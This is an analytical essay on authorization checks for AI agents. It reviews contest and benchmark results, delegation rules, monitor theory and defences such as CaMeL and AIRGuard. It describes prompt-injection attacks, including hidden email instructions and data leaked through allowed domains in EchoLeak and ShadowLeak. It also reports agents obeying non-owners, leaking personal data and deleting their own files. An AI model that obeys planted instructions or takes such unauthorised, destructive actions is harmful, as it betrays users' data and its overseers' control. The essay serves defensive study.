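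The zero is weak evidence of how a policy would perform if it also had to let useful payments through. One passage in *Before the Tool Call* describes the hardest tier as having no capabilities and a $0 limit, while another describes it as allowing transfers to listed recipients within limits. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, a follow-up from September, confirms that the tier granted no payment capability and calls the zero "structural rather than empirical". The function's second test therefore refuses every payment in that tier, and disconnecting the payment tool would have protected the money just as well.

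The success rate on the easiest tier is just as easy to misread, because the policy there allowed any recipient and most of the "successful" attacks did not break it. In 202 of the 788 attempts, the model never requested a transfer. The other 586 reached the check, which allowed 581 of them. Seven of the successful attacks came from an early period before the check was fully connected. The contest compared this policy, which allowed almost everything, with one that allowed nothing.

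The comparison was also not randomised, because participants chose which tiers to attempt. The hardest tier attracted more persistent attackers, though this would probably have made its result of zero harder to achieve. Uchibeke designed and analysed the test and also founded the company that develops the passport. Both papers disclose this.

### Replaying the attacks with payments allowed

The September follow-up is a much better test. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated bank. Each attack ran with and without the authorization check. At the three middle levels, the policy allowed payments up to a limit to one or three listed recipients, so the check had to distinguish permitted payments from forbidden ones.

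The models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Of the runs with the check, 25,370 still included a successful payment. Some combinations of model, attack and replay method ran under only one condition. Among the 68,970 that ran under both, the models made 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

Contestants caused most of the damage by pasting in fake output from the bank's verification tool that appeared to confirm the recipient was approved. This attack led to 111 forbidden payments across seven models when the models received the full conversation. It never worked against the check, which ignored the conversation and compared the actual recipient with the list. A check that ignores the conversation would also protect an invoice assistant from a persuasive email.

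The experiment defined a forbidden payment by the same list that the check enforced, so the zero is good evidence that the software applied its rule correctly under hostile input, but not that the rule was a good one. Payments to listed recipients could still have been fraudulent, and Uchibeke did not try to judge whether any were. All the requests came from attackers, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often the check would block an honest customer.

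Uchibeke also estimates how high the true rate of forbidden payments could be with the check, given that none occurred. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. Runs based on the same person's attacks are not independent, so Uchibeke counts the 790 contest sessions behind them instead, which gives an upper limit of 3/790, or about 0.38%. Without the check, attacks from 24 of the 790 sessions (3%) led to at least one forbidden payment. The improvement is real, but forbidden payments were already uncommon without the check. Five of the 14 models made none, and one session's attacks accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments.

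### Policies that depend on earlier steps

An authorization layer can't enforce some sensible rules by checking only the current call. For example, a company might forbid an agent to send outsiders any message that contains confidential data and was influenced by untrusted text. The arguments of an email function don't show whether untrusted text influenced the message.

Palumbo and colleagues built a system for such rules called PCAS, which a later version of their paper calls FORGE. It records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links to the earlier events on which it may depend. Before an action runs, a reference monitor traces these links backwards and applies the policy to what it finds. People write the policy in a form of Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The rule about confidential messages looks like this:

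Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the monitor denies action *a* if the action sends something outside, has been influenced by untrusted input, and carries secret data. Further rules define "tainted". Anything from an untrusted source is tainted, and so is anything that depends on something tainted. The second of these rules refers to itself, so unlike the Open Agent Passport's rules, it can spread the label through any number of steps and from one agent to another.

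Suppose an agent reads a document from a vendor, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email the vendor a summary. Each call might be acceptable alone, but the email depends on both earlier results, so it inherits their labels and the monitor blocks it.

PCAS raised compliance with customer service policies from 48% to 93% (from 43 to 84 of 90 runs), but this test covered only six selected tasks. The later version of the paper reports a broader test of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with three models each running every task four times. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. These gains are much smaller, but it is encouraging that success rose even though the system was blocking actions. One reason is that the agent receives an explanation of each refusal and can try again within the rules.

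Defending against planted instructions had greater drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts an attacker's instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Every configuration below used OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
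| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Checks on where each action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The passport contest lacked this kind of measurement. Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the stricter one also prevented most of the useful work, and even the looser one reduced the share of useful work completed by about 21 percentage points. This is partly because nobody can reliably tell which earlier text influenced a model's output. The system therefore assumes that every message the model received influenced it, so one untrusted document can taint everything that follows.

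The PCAS guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph records events and their links accurately. An extra link may cause the monitor to block a harmless action, and a missing link can hide the reason to block a harmful one. Palumbo and colleagues allow a language model to translate a policy from English into Datalog, but they warn that the translation carries no guarantee and needs checking before anyone relies on it.

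### Whose authority reaches the tool

A correct rule can still produce a wrong decision if the check applies it to the wrong principal. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers:

- **Layer 0** is the human user, such as the manager who wants the invoices paid.
- **Layer 1** is the operator, the organisation that sets up the agent and its policies.
- **Layer 2** is the orchestrator, the main agent, which plans the work and hands parts of it to others.
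- **Layer 3** contains the sub-agents that carry out those parts.
- **Layer 4** contains the tool endpoints, such as the mailbox and the bank's payment service.

The layers describe an order of authority, and real systems can branch or merge within it. The user is the source of legitimate authority, but the operator can prohibit something that the user requests. The orchestrator should therefore start with no more than both of them permit. If the manager may approve payments up to €20,000 and the company limits the assistant to €5,000, the assistant's limit is €5,000. A sub-agent that handles the Harrow Print invoice needs even less, perhaps permission to make one payment of €1,840 to one account. If Aₖ is the set of calls that layer k may make or approve, the requirement is:

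A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₀ ∩ A₁

Each agent's permissions must fall within those of the agent above it, and the first agent's must fall within what the user and operator both allow.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the danger of letting authority widen when one agent delegates to another. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. This is a confused deputy, and authentication would not reveal it because every credential in the chain is genuine. If delegation could only narrow authority, the sub-agent would have had no right to pay.

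Narrowing permissions also limits the damage a compromised sub-agent can do, and it means the final service doesn't have to trust every agent in the chain. Some access tokens enforce this narrowing with cryptography. For example, the holder of a macaroon can add a restriction such as "only this account" or "only until five o'clock" before passing the token on, and the next holder cannot remove it.

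Tokens work well for limits on accounts, amounts and times. But agents often delegate in ordinary language, and a computer cannot reliably check that "Sort out the Harrow Print invoice" grants less authority than "Pay the invoices that came in today". Surapani and colleagues found no shared vocabulary that would let agents built on different software verify each other's limits. The first version of the Open Agent Passport has no formal rules for delegation, although Uchibeke planned to add them in the next version.

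The narrowing rule covers only authority that someone passes down the chain. Services often also need powers that their callers lack. A bank's payment service, for example, can change the bank's ledger, which no customer may touch, because the bank gave it that power. The narrowing rule does not limit such powers, so the service must itself check whether each caller is entitled to have it use them.

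## Which failures a check on actions can rule out

Some harms get past an authorization layer even when it applies the right rule to the right principal. A check prevents a harm only if four conditions hold:

1. The harmful action reaches the check before it runs.
2. The action looks different there from permitted actions.
3. The policy forbids it.
4. Refusing it does no harm.

This list is a test for sorting the failures in this and later sections, not a published standard. The invoice assistant example shows how a failure can get past the check when one condition is missing.

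**Some harmful outputs never reach the check.** An attacker sends the assistant a forged email saying that Harrow Print has changed banks. The assistant does not request a payment, but it ends its run with the message "Please pay €1,840 to the new account by hand", and the manager does so. The message is not a tool call, so it does not pass through the check. Uchibeke places text that goes straight to a reader outside the scope of the Open Agent Passport.

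A check on actions can't rule out a harmful action that looks the same as a permitted one. For example, Harrow Print sends an invoice for €1,840 for leaflets it never delivered. The payment request has the same account and amount as a genuine one, so no rule about accounts and amounts can tell them apart.

**No rule forbids the action.** The assistant pays the same invoice twice. The request includes the invoice number, so the check has the information it needs to catch the duplicate, but nobody wrote a rule against paying an invoice twice.

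**A refusal can cause harm.** On the last day for paying an insurance premium of €900, the assistant misreads the amount as €9,000. The check refuses the payment because it exceeds the €5,000 limit. The company avoids overpaying, but its insurance lapses at midnight.

Each gap needs a different fix. Someone can write a missing rule in an afternoon, but telling a false invoice from a real one requires information the check doesn't have, such as a delivery record.

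### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out a general limit on checks of this kind. The paper considers monitors that watch a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. An execution is one run of a program, written as a sequence of steps. A property is a policy that judges each execution by itself. It is a safety property if every violation shows up within a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. If σ is an execution, the definition is:

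σ violates the policy ⇒ for some i, every execution that starts with the first i steps of σ also violates it

A monitor can't stop a violation that never shows in any finite sequence of steps, because there is no point at which it could act. It also can't allow a bad beginning that a later step could repair, because the program might stop before that step.

Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file:

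- Send a message, then read a file: the monitor allows both steps.
- Read a file, then send a message: the monitor stops the program before the second step.

The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Ordinary access control is also a safety property, and so is a cap on the day's total payments, since a monitor can keep a running total. The Open Agent Passport's function evaluates each call separately, so it enforces less than the theory allows. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in current agent authorization.

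An authorization layer usually refuses one call and lets the agent try something else, whereas Schneider's monitor shuts the program down. But Schneider considered monitors that can also notify the program of a violation and let it continue, and found that they enforce no additional policies.

A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the service" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the ten seconds have passed, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider also describes a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller could do nothing at all. For the same reason, refusing actions can't make the invoice assistant pay a bill on time.

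The result also depends on the first of the four conditions, because the rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### Why leaks are harder than forbidden actions

An information-flow policy limits what people can infer about a secret from what they can observe. Suppose the company has secretly decided whether to keep Harrow Print as a supplier, and the assistant acknowledges the printer's latest invoice:

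- The contract continues: "Thanks, we have your invoice."
- The contract ends: "Thank you, we have your invoice."

Each email is harmless on its own, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the decision from the greeting. The leak is a difference between two possible runs, and a monitor observes only the run that happens.

The classic policy against such leaks is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it as a condition on T, the set of all executions a system could have:

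for every t in T, there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t

If the assistant writes "Thanks" by default, the run in which it learns that the contract will end has no such partner, so the system violates the policy. Nobody could establish the violation from one run. Clarkson and Schneider call policies on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*, and every information-flow policy they examined was one.

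Blocking more actions can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. Removing the options to output a fixed 0 or 1 leaves only the secret bit, so every output reveals it. This can't happen with safety properties, because removing executions never violates them.

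Schneider notes that monitors described as protection against leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding every message after the program reads a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. The stricter policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested against planted instructions works the same way, and it blocked most of the useful work.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking policies that compare executions, including some for monitoring. These methods are hard to apply to an agent in advance because nobody can describe every run it could produce.

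### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor with more options can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later, which they call edit automata. Suppose the company's policy is that every withdrawal must have an entry in the accounts:

- The assistant withdraws €1,840, then records it: the monitor holds the withdrawal until it sees the record, then releases both.
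- The assistant withdraws €1,840, then crashes: the monitor releases nothing.

A rule that every withdrawal must be followed by a record is not a safety property, because a withdrawal breaks the rule only until it is recorded. A monitor that could only allow or stop actions would have to block every withdrawal or risk leaving one unrecorded.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. A property is reasonable if doing nothing is valid and a computer can decide whether any finite execution is valid. In a renewal property, an endless execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. For example, an endless series of complete transactions is valid because the execution is valid again at the end of each transaction. Renewal properties include every safety property and some other policies, such as a requirement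 that any program that acts must eventually run an audit.

The monitor holds an action but makes it appear to the program that the action has already happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email, because a program that needs a reply before it can continue must actually send the message, and nobody can then undo it. Actions whose effect depends on when they run cause similar problems. Holding actions therefore suits database changes better than messages to strangers. These monitors still observe only one execution, so they can't enforce noninterference either.

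### The claim that authorization is the problem

Agents are able to do many things that they shouldn't. At the start of *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke calls this gap "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment means getting an AI model's aims and behaviour to match what people want, mainly through training. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Agents can do things they shouldn't, because their tools and credentials allow it.
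2. Training makes bad requests rarer but can't guarantee that any particular request is acceptable.
3. A check outside the model can apply a written policy to every call and reach the same decision each time.
4. People can write down what an agent should do as a policy of this kind.

If all four are true, companies can close the gap with authorization, whatever the model tries to do. Uchibeke compares the situation to early shared computers, which lacked role-based permissions, and early web services, which had no standard way for a user to delegate access. In both cases, engineers solved the problem with new infrastructure.

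The first three premises are well supported. As evidence for the gap, Uchibeke cites an experiment in which six agents with memory and command-line access ran for 14 days. The agents leaked social security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request. Surapani and colleagues support a similar view of prompt injection, describing it as a way to give outside text the user's authority. They say the model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, but never the decision itself.

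Uchibeke leaves the fourth premise unstated, and it is much weaker. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to stop suppliers from complaining about late payment. The assistant begins paying every invoice within a minute, including Harrow Print's €1,840 invoice for 2,000 misprinted brochures, which the company meant to dispute. The check allows the payment because Harrow Print is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit, and the invoice is genuine. The check has worked as designed, but by paying, the company loses its best means of getting a reprint.

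Adding a rule against paying disputed invoices, and recording disputes where the check can read them, would be a sensible fix for this case, but it comes after the loss. An agent with a badly chosen goal can still find another action that nobody thought to forbid. A defender of the claim could say that the policy was merely incomplete, but if "authorization" includes every rule that people would have wanted in hindsight, the claim becomes true by definition. The policy's author then has to specify what people want in every situation, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

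Uchibeke's detailed position is more modest than the slogan. Uchibeke states that the passport does not cover permitted actions with unintended side effects. The paper's recommended protection has four layers, which are alignment, authorization, sandboxing and evaluation after the fact, and Uchibeke warns that removing any of them leaves a gap.

One of the paper's own examples is also ambiguous. In the 14-day experiment, agents destroyed their own infrastructure to protect secrets. A rule could have protected the servers, so this was partly an authorization failure. But destroying them to keep a secret also showed bad judgement, which a new rule would not improve. The slogan is right about actions that an agent never needs for its job, such as paying an unlisted account, but wrong about bad choices among the actions that the job requires.

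### Taking the policy from the user's request

One reply is that the user's request can supply the missing part of the policy. A company may let its assistant read, export and delete records because different jobs need each of these, but a request for a summary needs only the first. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, from June 2026, describes a system that narrows an agent's permissions for each request:

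1. A gateway between the agent and the company's services takes the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages and tool results cannot add permissions.
2. A classifier, which may use fixed rules, a language model or both, turns the message into an *intent certificate*. This is a short-lived record of the kinds of action requested, the records and amounts involved, the classifier's confidence, and an expiry time.
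3. The gateway removes any tool that the certificate doesn't cover from the list that the agent's model sees.
4. When the model requests a call, the gateway compares its arguments and likely effect with the certificate. It can refuse the call, ask the user to clarify, send it for review or run it.

For example, if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the model requests one of 2,350, the gateway refuses because the certificate doesn't cover that amount. If the user asks the model to find duplicate records and delete whichever one they approve, the gateway first issues a certificate for searching, then issues one for deletion only after the user has chosen a record.

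The rule for running a call has this form:

allowed = permitted by the company's standing policy AND certificate valid AND call fits certificate

Because all three parts must be true, a faulty certificate can't permit anything that the standing policy forbids. This weakens Mellafe Zuvic's objection to policies written by language models, at least for certificates that only narrow the policy. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder because it also requires a certificate no broader than the request and an estimate of each call's effect that omits nothing.

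Writing an accurate certificate proved difficult in the tests. Three openly available models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each classified 55 invented requests. They identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records or other resources in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at both, yet it marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution, a label the gateway is designed to override.

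The researchers then ran the whole system on 34 invented tasks, three times with each model.

| Type of trial | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request | 198 | 40 unsafe drafts accepted, no unsafe action completed |
| Ordinary request | 108 | None completed without review, 36 saved as drafts for review |

The certificates may not be the reason for the zero in the first row, because the gateway already had other controls, such as saving changes as drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, those controls alone also let no unsafe action complete. The study did not run the real models without certificates, so we can't tell how much the certificates added.

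One way a classifier can err is by making the certificate too broad, so that only the standing policy limits the agent and the user's request no longer does. This happened in the 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of them, the certificate failed to hold the agent to the requested amount, and in the other 16, a disguised deletion passed as the creation of a record. A draft changes nothing by itself, but a tired reviewer might approve it, and the study included no human reviewers.

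A certificate that is too narrow, or a gateway that reads it too strictly, stops useful work. Stricter checks applied to the recorded runs eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15. The researchers wrote these checks after seeing the failures, so even this result may be optimistic. But most of the lost work came from malformed calls, which the model produced in 67 of the 108 ordinary trials.

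The invoice assistant's instruction, "Pay the invoices that came in today", does not specify a supplier or an amount. Those details are in the emails, which the gateway must not use to write the certificate. The gateway would have to ask the manager about each invoice or issue a certificate so broad that it adds little to the approved list and the €5,000 limit. A certificate also would not have stopped the company from paying for the misprinted brochures, because the assistant was following the manager's request to pay promptly.

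### OWASP's categories under the four conditions

Uchibeke reports full or partial coverage of eight of OWASP's ten agentic risks, but several of the names in that comparison, such as "Excessive Agency", are not on OWASP's published list. The table below applies the four conditions to the published categories. "Prevented" means that a check can stop the failure. "Limited" means that the failure can still happen but a check can block some of the resulting harm. "Untouched" means that a check can do neither. The ratings assume a sound policy and a check that every tool call passes through. Some of the ratings are debatable.

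| Category | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Limited | The check refuses forbidden actions, but a hijacked agent can still misuse permitted ones. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Limited | Limits on arguments stop some bad calls. Deleting a valid record can look just like deleting an old one. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Prevented | A call that exceeds someone's rights is visibly different from a permitted one, if the check knows whose authority the call uses. |
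| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Limited | The check can refuse unapproved components. An approved one can do harm inside its own code, without a tool call. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Limited | A ban on running code would prevent this, but coding agents need to run code, and the check can't see what it does next. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Limited | The false memory remains. The check blocks only later actions that break a rule. |
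| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Limited | Exposing a forged message is a job for authentication. The check can still refuse a forbidden action that the message requests. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Limited | Caps on the number of actions slow the spread, but every step may be permitted, and a refusal can stall other agents. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Untouched | The misleading explanation is not a tool call, and the person's approval makes the harmful action a permitted one. |
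| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Limited | The check refuses forbidden calls, but the agent can pursue its own aim through permitted ones. |

The harm that remains under the eight "limited" ratings varies widely, because it depends on what the permitted actions can do. A hijacked invoice assistant can misuse only payments to approved suppliers, up to €5,000 at a time, but a hijacked assistant that may email anyone can leak everything it can read.

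## Email: instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Suppose the invoice company also lets its assistant answer the shared mailbox. Anyone who knows the address can put text into the model's input. The mailbox contains contracts, prices and password-reset messages, and someone who can read a reset message can often take over the account. The assistant can also email what it finds in the mailbox to outsiders.

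The programmer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An assistant that only summarises mail for the manager could do without outside communication, but one that answers mail needs all three.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

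Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to VentureBeat. In a direct injection, the user types something meant to override the developer's or operator's rules. In an indirect injection, an outsider puts the instructions in material the agent reads through a tool, such as an email, a web page or a file. Attacks by email are indirect, and the user is usually the victim.

The idea of a confused deputy is much older, and Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company ran a shared computer with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the company's billing records, so it had permission to write there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have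 permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

An email agent can fail in much the same way. A stranger who can't open the mailbox gets the agent, which can, to pass on the contents. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem.

The analogy is imperfect because an email agent can mistake data for instructions, which Hardy's compiler never did. The compiler was meant to receive a file name and did, but an agent reading what should be a question about an invoice may act on a command hidden in it.

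Hardy's remedy also doesn't carry over well. He proposed using capabilities, in the older sense of unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and nobody without rights to the billing file could supply a token for it. The email agent, however, acts with the manager's authority, and the manager is allowed to forward a contract or a reset message, so checking only the manager's rights would not stop the theft. The system would also need to check whose text led to the action.

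### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Two documented cases from 2025 show how this works in widely used products. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the flaw to Copilot combining outsiders' emails with internal documents in a single input. An instruction planted in an email could make Copilot put confidential data into a link in its answer, and the employee's app then opened the link without the employee clicking on anything.

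Microsoft had a classifier for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted sites. The attack got past all three, partly by sending the data through a Microsoft service on the list. It could reach anything Copilot could read for that employee. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

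Reddy and Gujral consider EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to extract data from a live AI product. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison's description seems more accurate, though EchoLeak needed no click, which makes it worse than an attack that does.

ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which gathers material for reports. Users could connect the agent to Gmail and let it browse the web. Radware, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *ShadowLeak* that an email could contain instructions invisible to the user, such as white text on a white background. When the user asked the agent to research their mailbox, it read the instructions and opened a web address that contained personal data from other emails.

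The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer couldn't have seen it on its own network. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail but expected it to work through other connected sources, such as cloud drives and calendars. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal reported that the researchers found no evidence that attackers had used it.

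A check on the email function would have missed both leaks, however strict its list of allowed recipients, because neither involved sending an email. In the EchoLeak case, the data left through the text of an answer from Copilot, which couldn't send email on its own. In the ShadowLeak case, the agent leaked the data by opening a web address. OpenAI could have checked that tool call, but a customer's own authorization layer had nothing to intercept.

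Similar problems continued in 2026:

- Early in the year, the security firm PromptArmor got private data out of Anthropic's Cowork agent through Anthropic's own API address, which the sandbox allowed. VentureBeat reports that this worked even with Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. As with EchoLeak, the list of permitted destinations included a service that could pass data on.
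- Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw, published in June, that let an outsider obtain information over a network. Microsoft classed it as command injection, a category that is broader than prompt injection. The company disclosed another leak in Copilot the same year, in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, and again customers had nothing to install.
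- In July, Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude's extension accepted a forged click as a real one. Here the attacker imitated the user directly, so tracing the origin of email text would not have helped.

All of these came from researchers or the companies themselves. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing their own tools for indirect injection, so the absence of known victims in 2025 is little reassurance.

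### Agents that deferred to the wrong people

An attacker may not need to hide the instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and a command line, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who was supposed to have more authority than anyone else. This is the experiment Uchibeke cites as evidence of an authorization problem. The agents had no restrictions on tool use, so the results mostly reflect how well the models judged authority by themselves.

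| Who made the request | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A non-owner who claimed to be in a hurry | Handed over a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine |
| A non-owner who asked for whole emails | Disclosed a social security number, bank details and medical information, all invented for the test, after refusing a direct request for the number |
| A non-owner using the owner's display name in a new private chat | Deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access |
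| A non-owner who could edit an online document that the agent used as its rules | Removed people from the chat server, sent unauthorized emails and tried to get other agents to shut down |

One agent also wiped its own email setup after someone other than its owner asked it to delete a secret. The owner could no longer use the email client, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

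In the same study, an agent refused instructions disguised in code, written inside an image, or presented as official settings, and it kept refusing through more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. The agents resisted text that looked like an attack but often complied with ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them. This weakness may persist. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September 2026 safety report, identifies accepting unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

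Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen, and they didn't record every failed attempt. Some of the failures look easy to prevent. The impostor succeeded because the agent relied on a display name, which anyone can change. A rule tied to the owner's permanent account number would have blocked those requests. But the agents disclosed the emails in chat, so that rule would have to cover chat replies as well as email. And no check on the agent's actions would have stopped the researcher who disabled a mail server by sending it just over ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each.

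### Three policies for sending email

How much an authorization layer can do depends on what its policy says about outgoing messages. Suppose the invoice company is choosing between three:

- **Open sending:** the assistant may email anyone.
- **Recipient list:** it may email only addresses that staff have approved.
- **Origin rule:** the check refuses any email whose recipient or content derives from untrusted text.

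The manager asks the assistant to answer the morning's email. One message comes from a stranger and contains hidden instructions to forward the bank's password-reset link. Another comes from Harrow Print's real address, but someone has broken into that account and hidden a request for a rival printer's prices in the message. The other messages are legitimate. Later, the manager asks the assistant to send a report to a new accountant.

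| Email the assistant tries to send | Open sending | Recipient list | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reset link, to the stranger | Sent | Refused | Refused |
| A rival's prices, to Harrow Print | Sent | Sent | Refused |
| The company's opening hours, to a new customer who asked | Sent | Refused | Refused |
| The date of a payment, to Harrow Print, which asked | Sent | Sent | Refused |
| A report from the company's database, to an accountant whose address the manager typed | Sent | Refused | Sent |

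Open sending blocks neither useful work nor attacks, so the company's only protection is the model's own resistance to hidden instructions. The recipient list prevents the theft of the reset link, however persuasive the hidden text is. But it also stops the agent from emailing any new customer, and it treats proper and improper messages to Harrow Print the same way.

The origin rule blocks both attacks, but it also blocks every reply, since a reply takes its recipient and subject from the incoming message. The rule would suit an assistant that sends reports, but not one that answers mail. The strictest policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested had a similar drawback.

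To be usable, the origin rule has to allow some untrusted text for some purposes. For example, Harrow Print may supply the number of the invoice it is asking about, but not the list of documents it wants. To enforce this, the software has to track where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that keeps the model that chooses the agent's steps from reading text that might corrupt those steps. Suppose the manager types, "Tell Harrow Print when we paid its latest invoice."

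1. A planning model receives the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds Harrow Print's latest email, extracts the invoice number, looks up the payment date and sends the date to the address in the supplier records.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the invoice number, another model reads the email and returns it. This model has no tools.
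4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the labels with the recipient.

Hidden text in Harrow Print's email can't add a step, because the planning model never receives it. It can still corrupt a value, for example by supplying the number of a rival's invoice so that the program looks up the wrong payment. The policy can use the labels to block the program from sending one supplier's payment details to another.

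On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but it affects a type of request that people often make of an email assistant. If the manager says "Do whatever Anna asks in her message", the steps are in the email, so the planning model can't write a program for them. Someone also has to write policies for the tools. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a summary is true, so a false statement planted in an email can still reach the manager.

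### AIRGuard: text can inform but not authorize

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach, letting untrusted text influence what an agent does but not authorize it. Before each tool call, the system identifies the kind of action, its target, its likely effect and the material that most directly prompted it. It then checks the action against a record of what the agent is permitted to do. Those permissions must come from the user or a trusted policy, and they are limited in scope and duration. A web page or an email can't extend them.

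AIRGuard also estimates how risky the action is and keeps a log of earlier steps, so it can react to a sequence such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside address. It can allow a call, record it for audit, ask the user, inspect it further, run it in a sandbox, quarantine it or block it. The risk estimate can make the response stricter but can never permit an action that the authority record doesn't cover.

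Under this design, "Answer this morning's email" could authorize replies to the people who wrote that morning. The assistant could then tell the new customer the opening hours, which the recipient list and the origin rule would each prevent. It could not forward the reset link to a third party. But if the stranger's hidden text asked for the link in a *reply*, the manager's request would cover that recipient, and only the risk estimate or a separate rule about secrets could stop the assistant from sending the link.

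Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on DTAP-150, a set of 50 ordinary and 100 malicious tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

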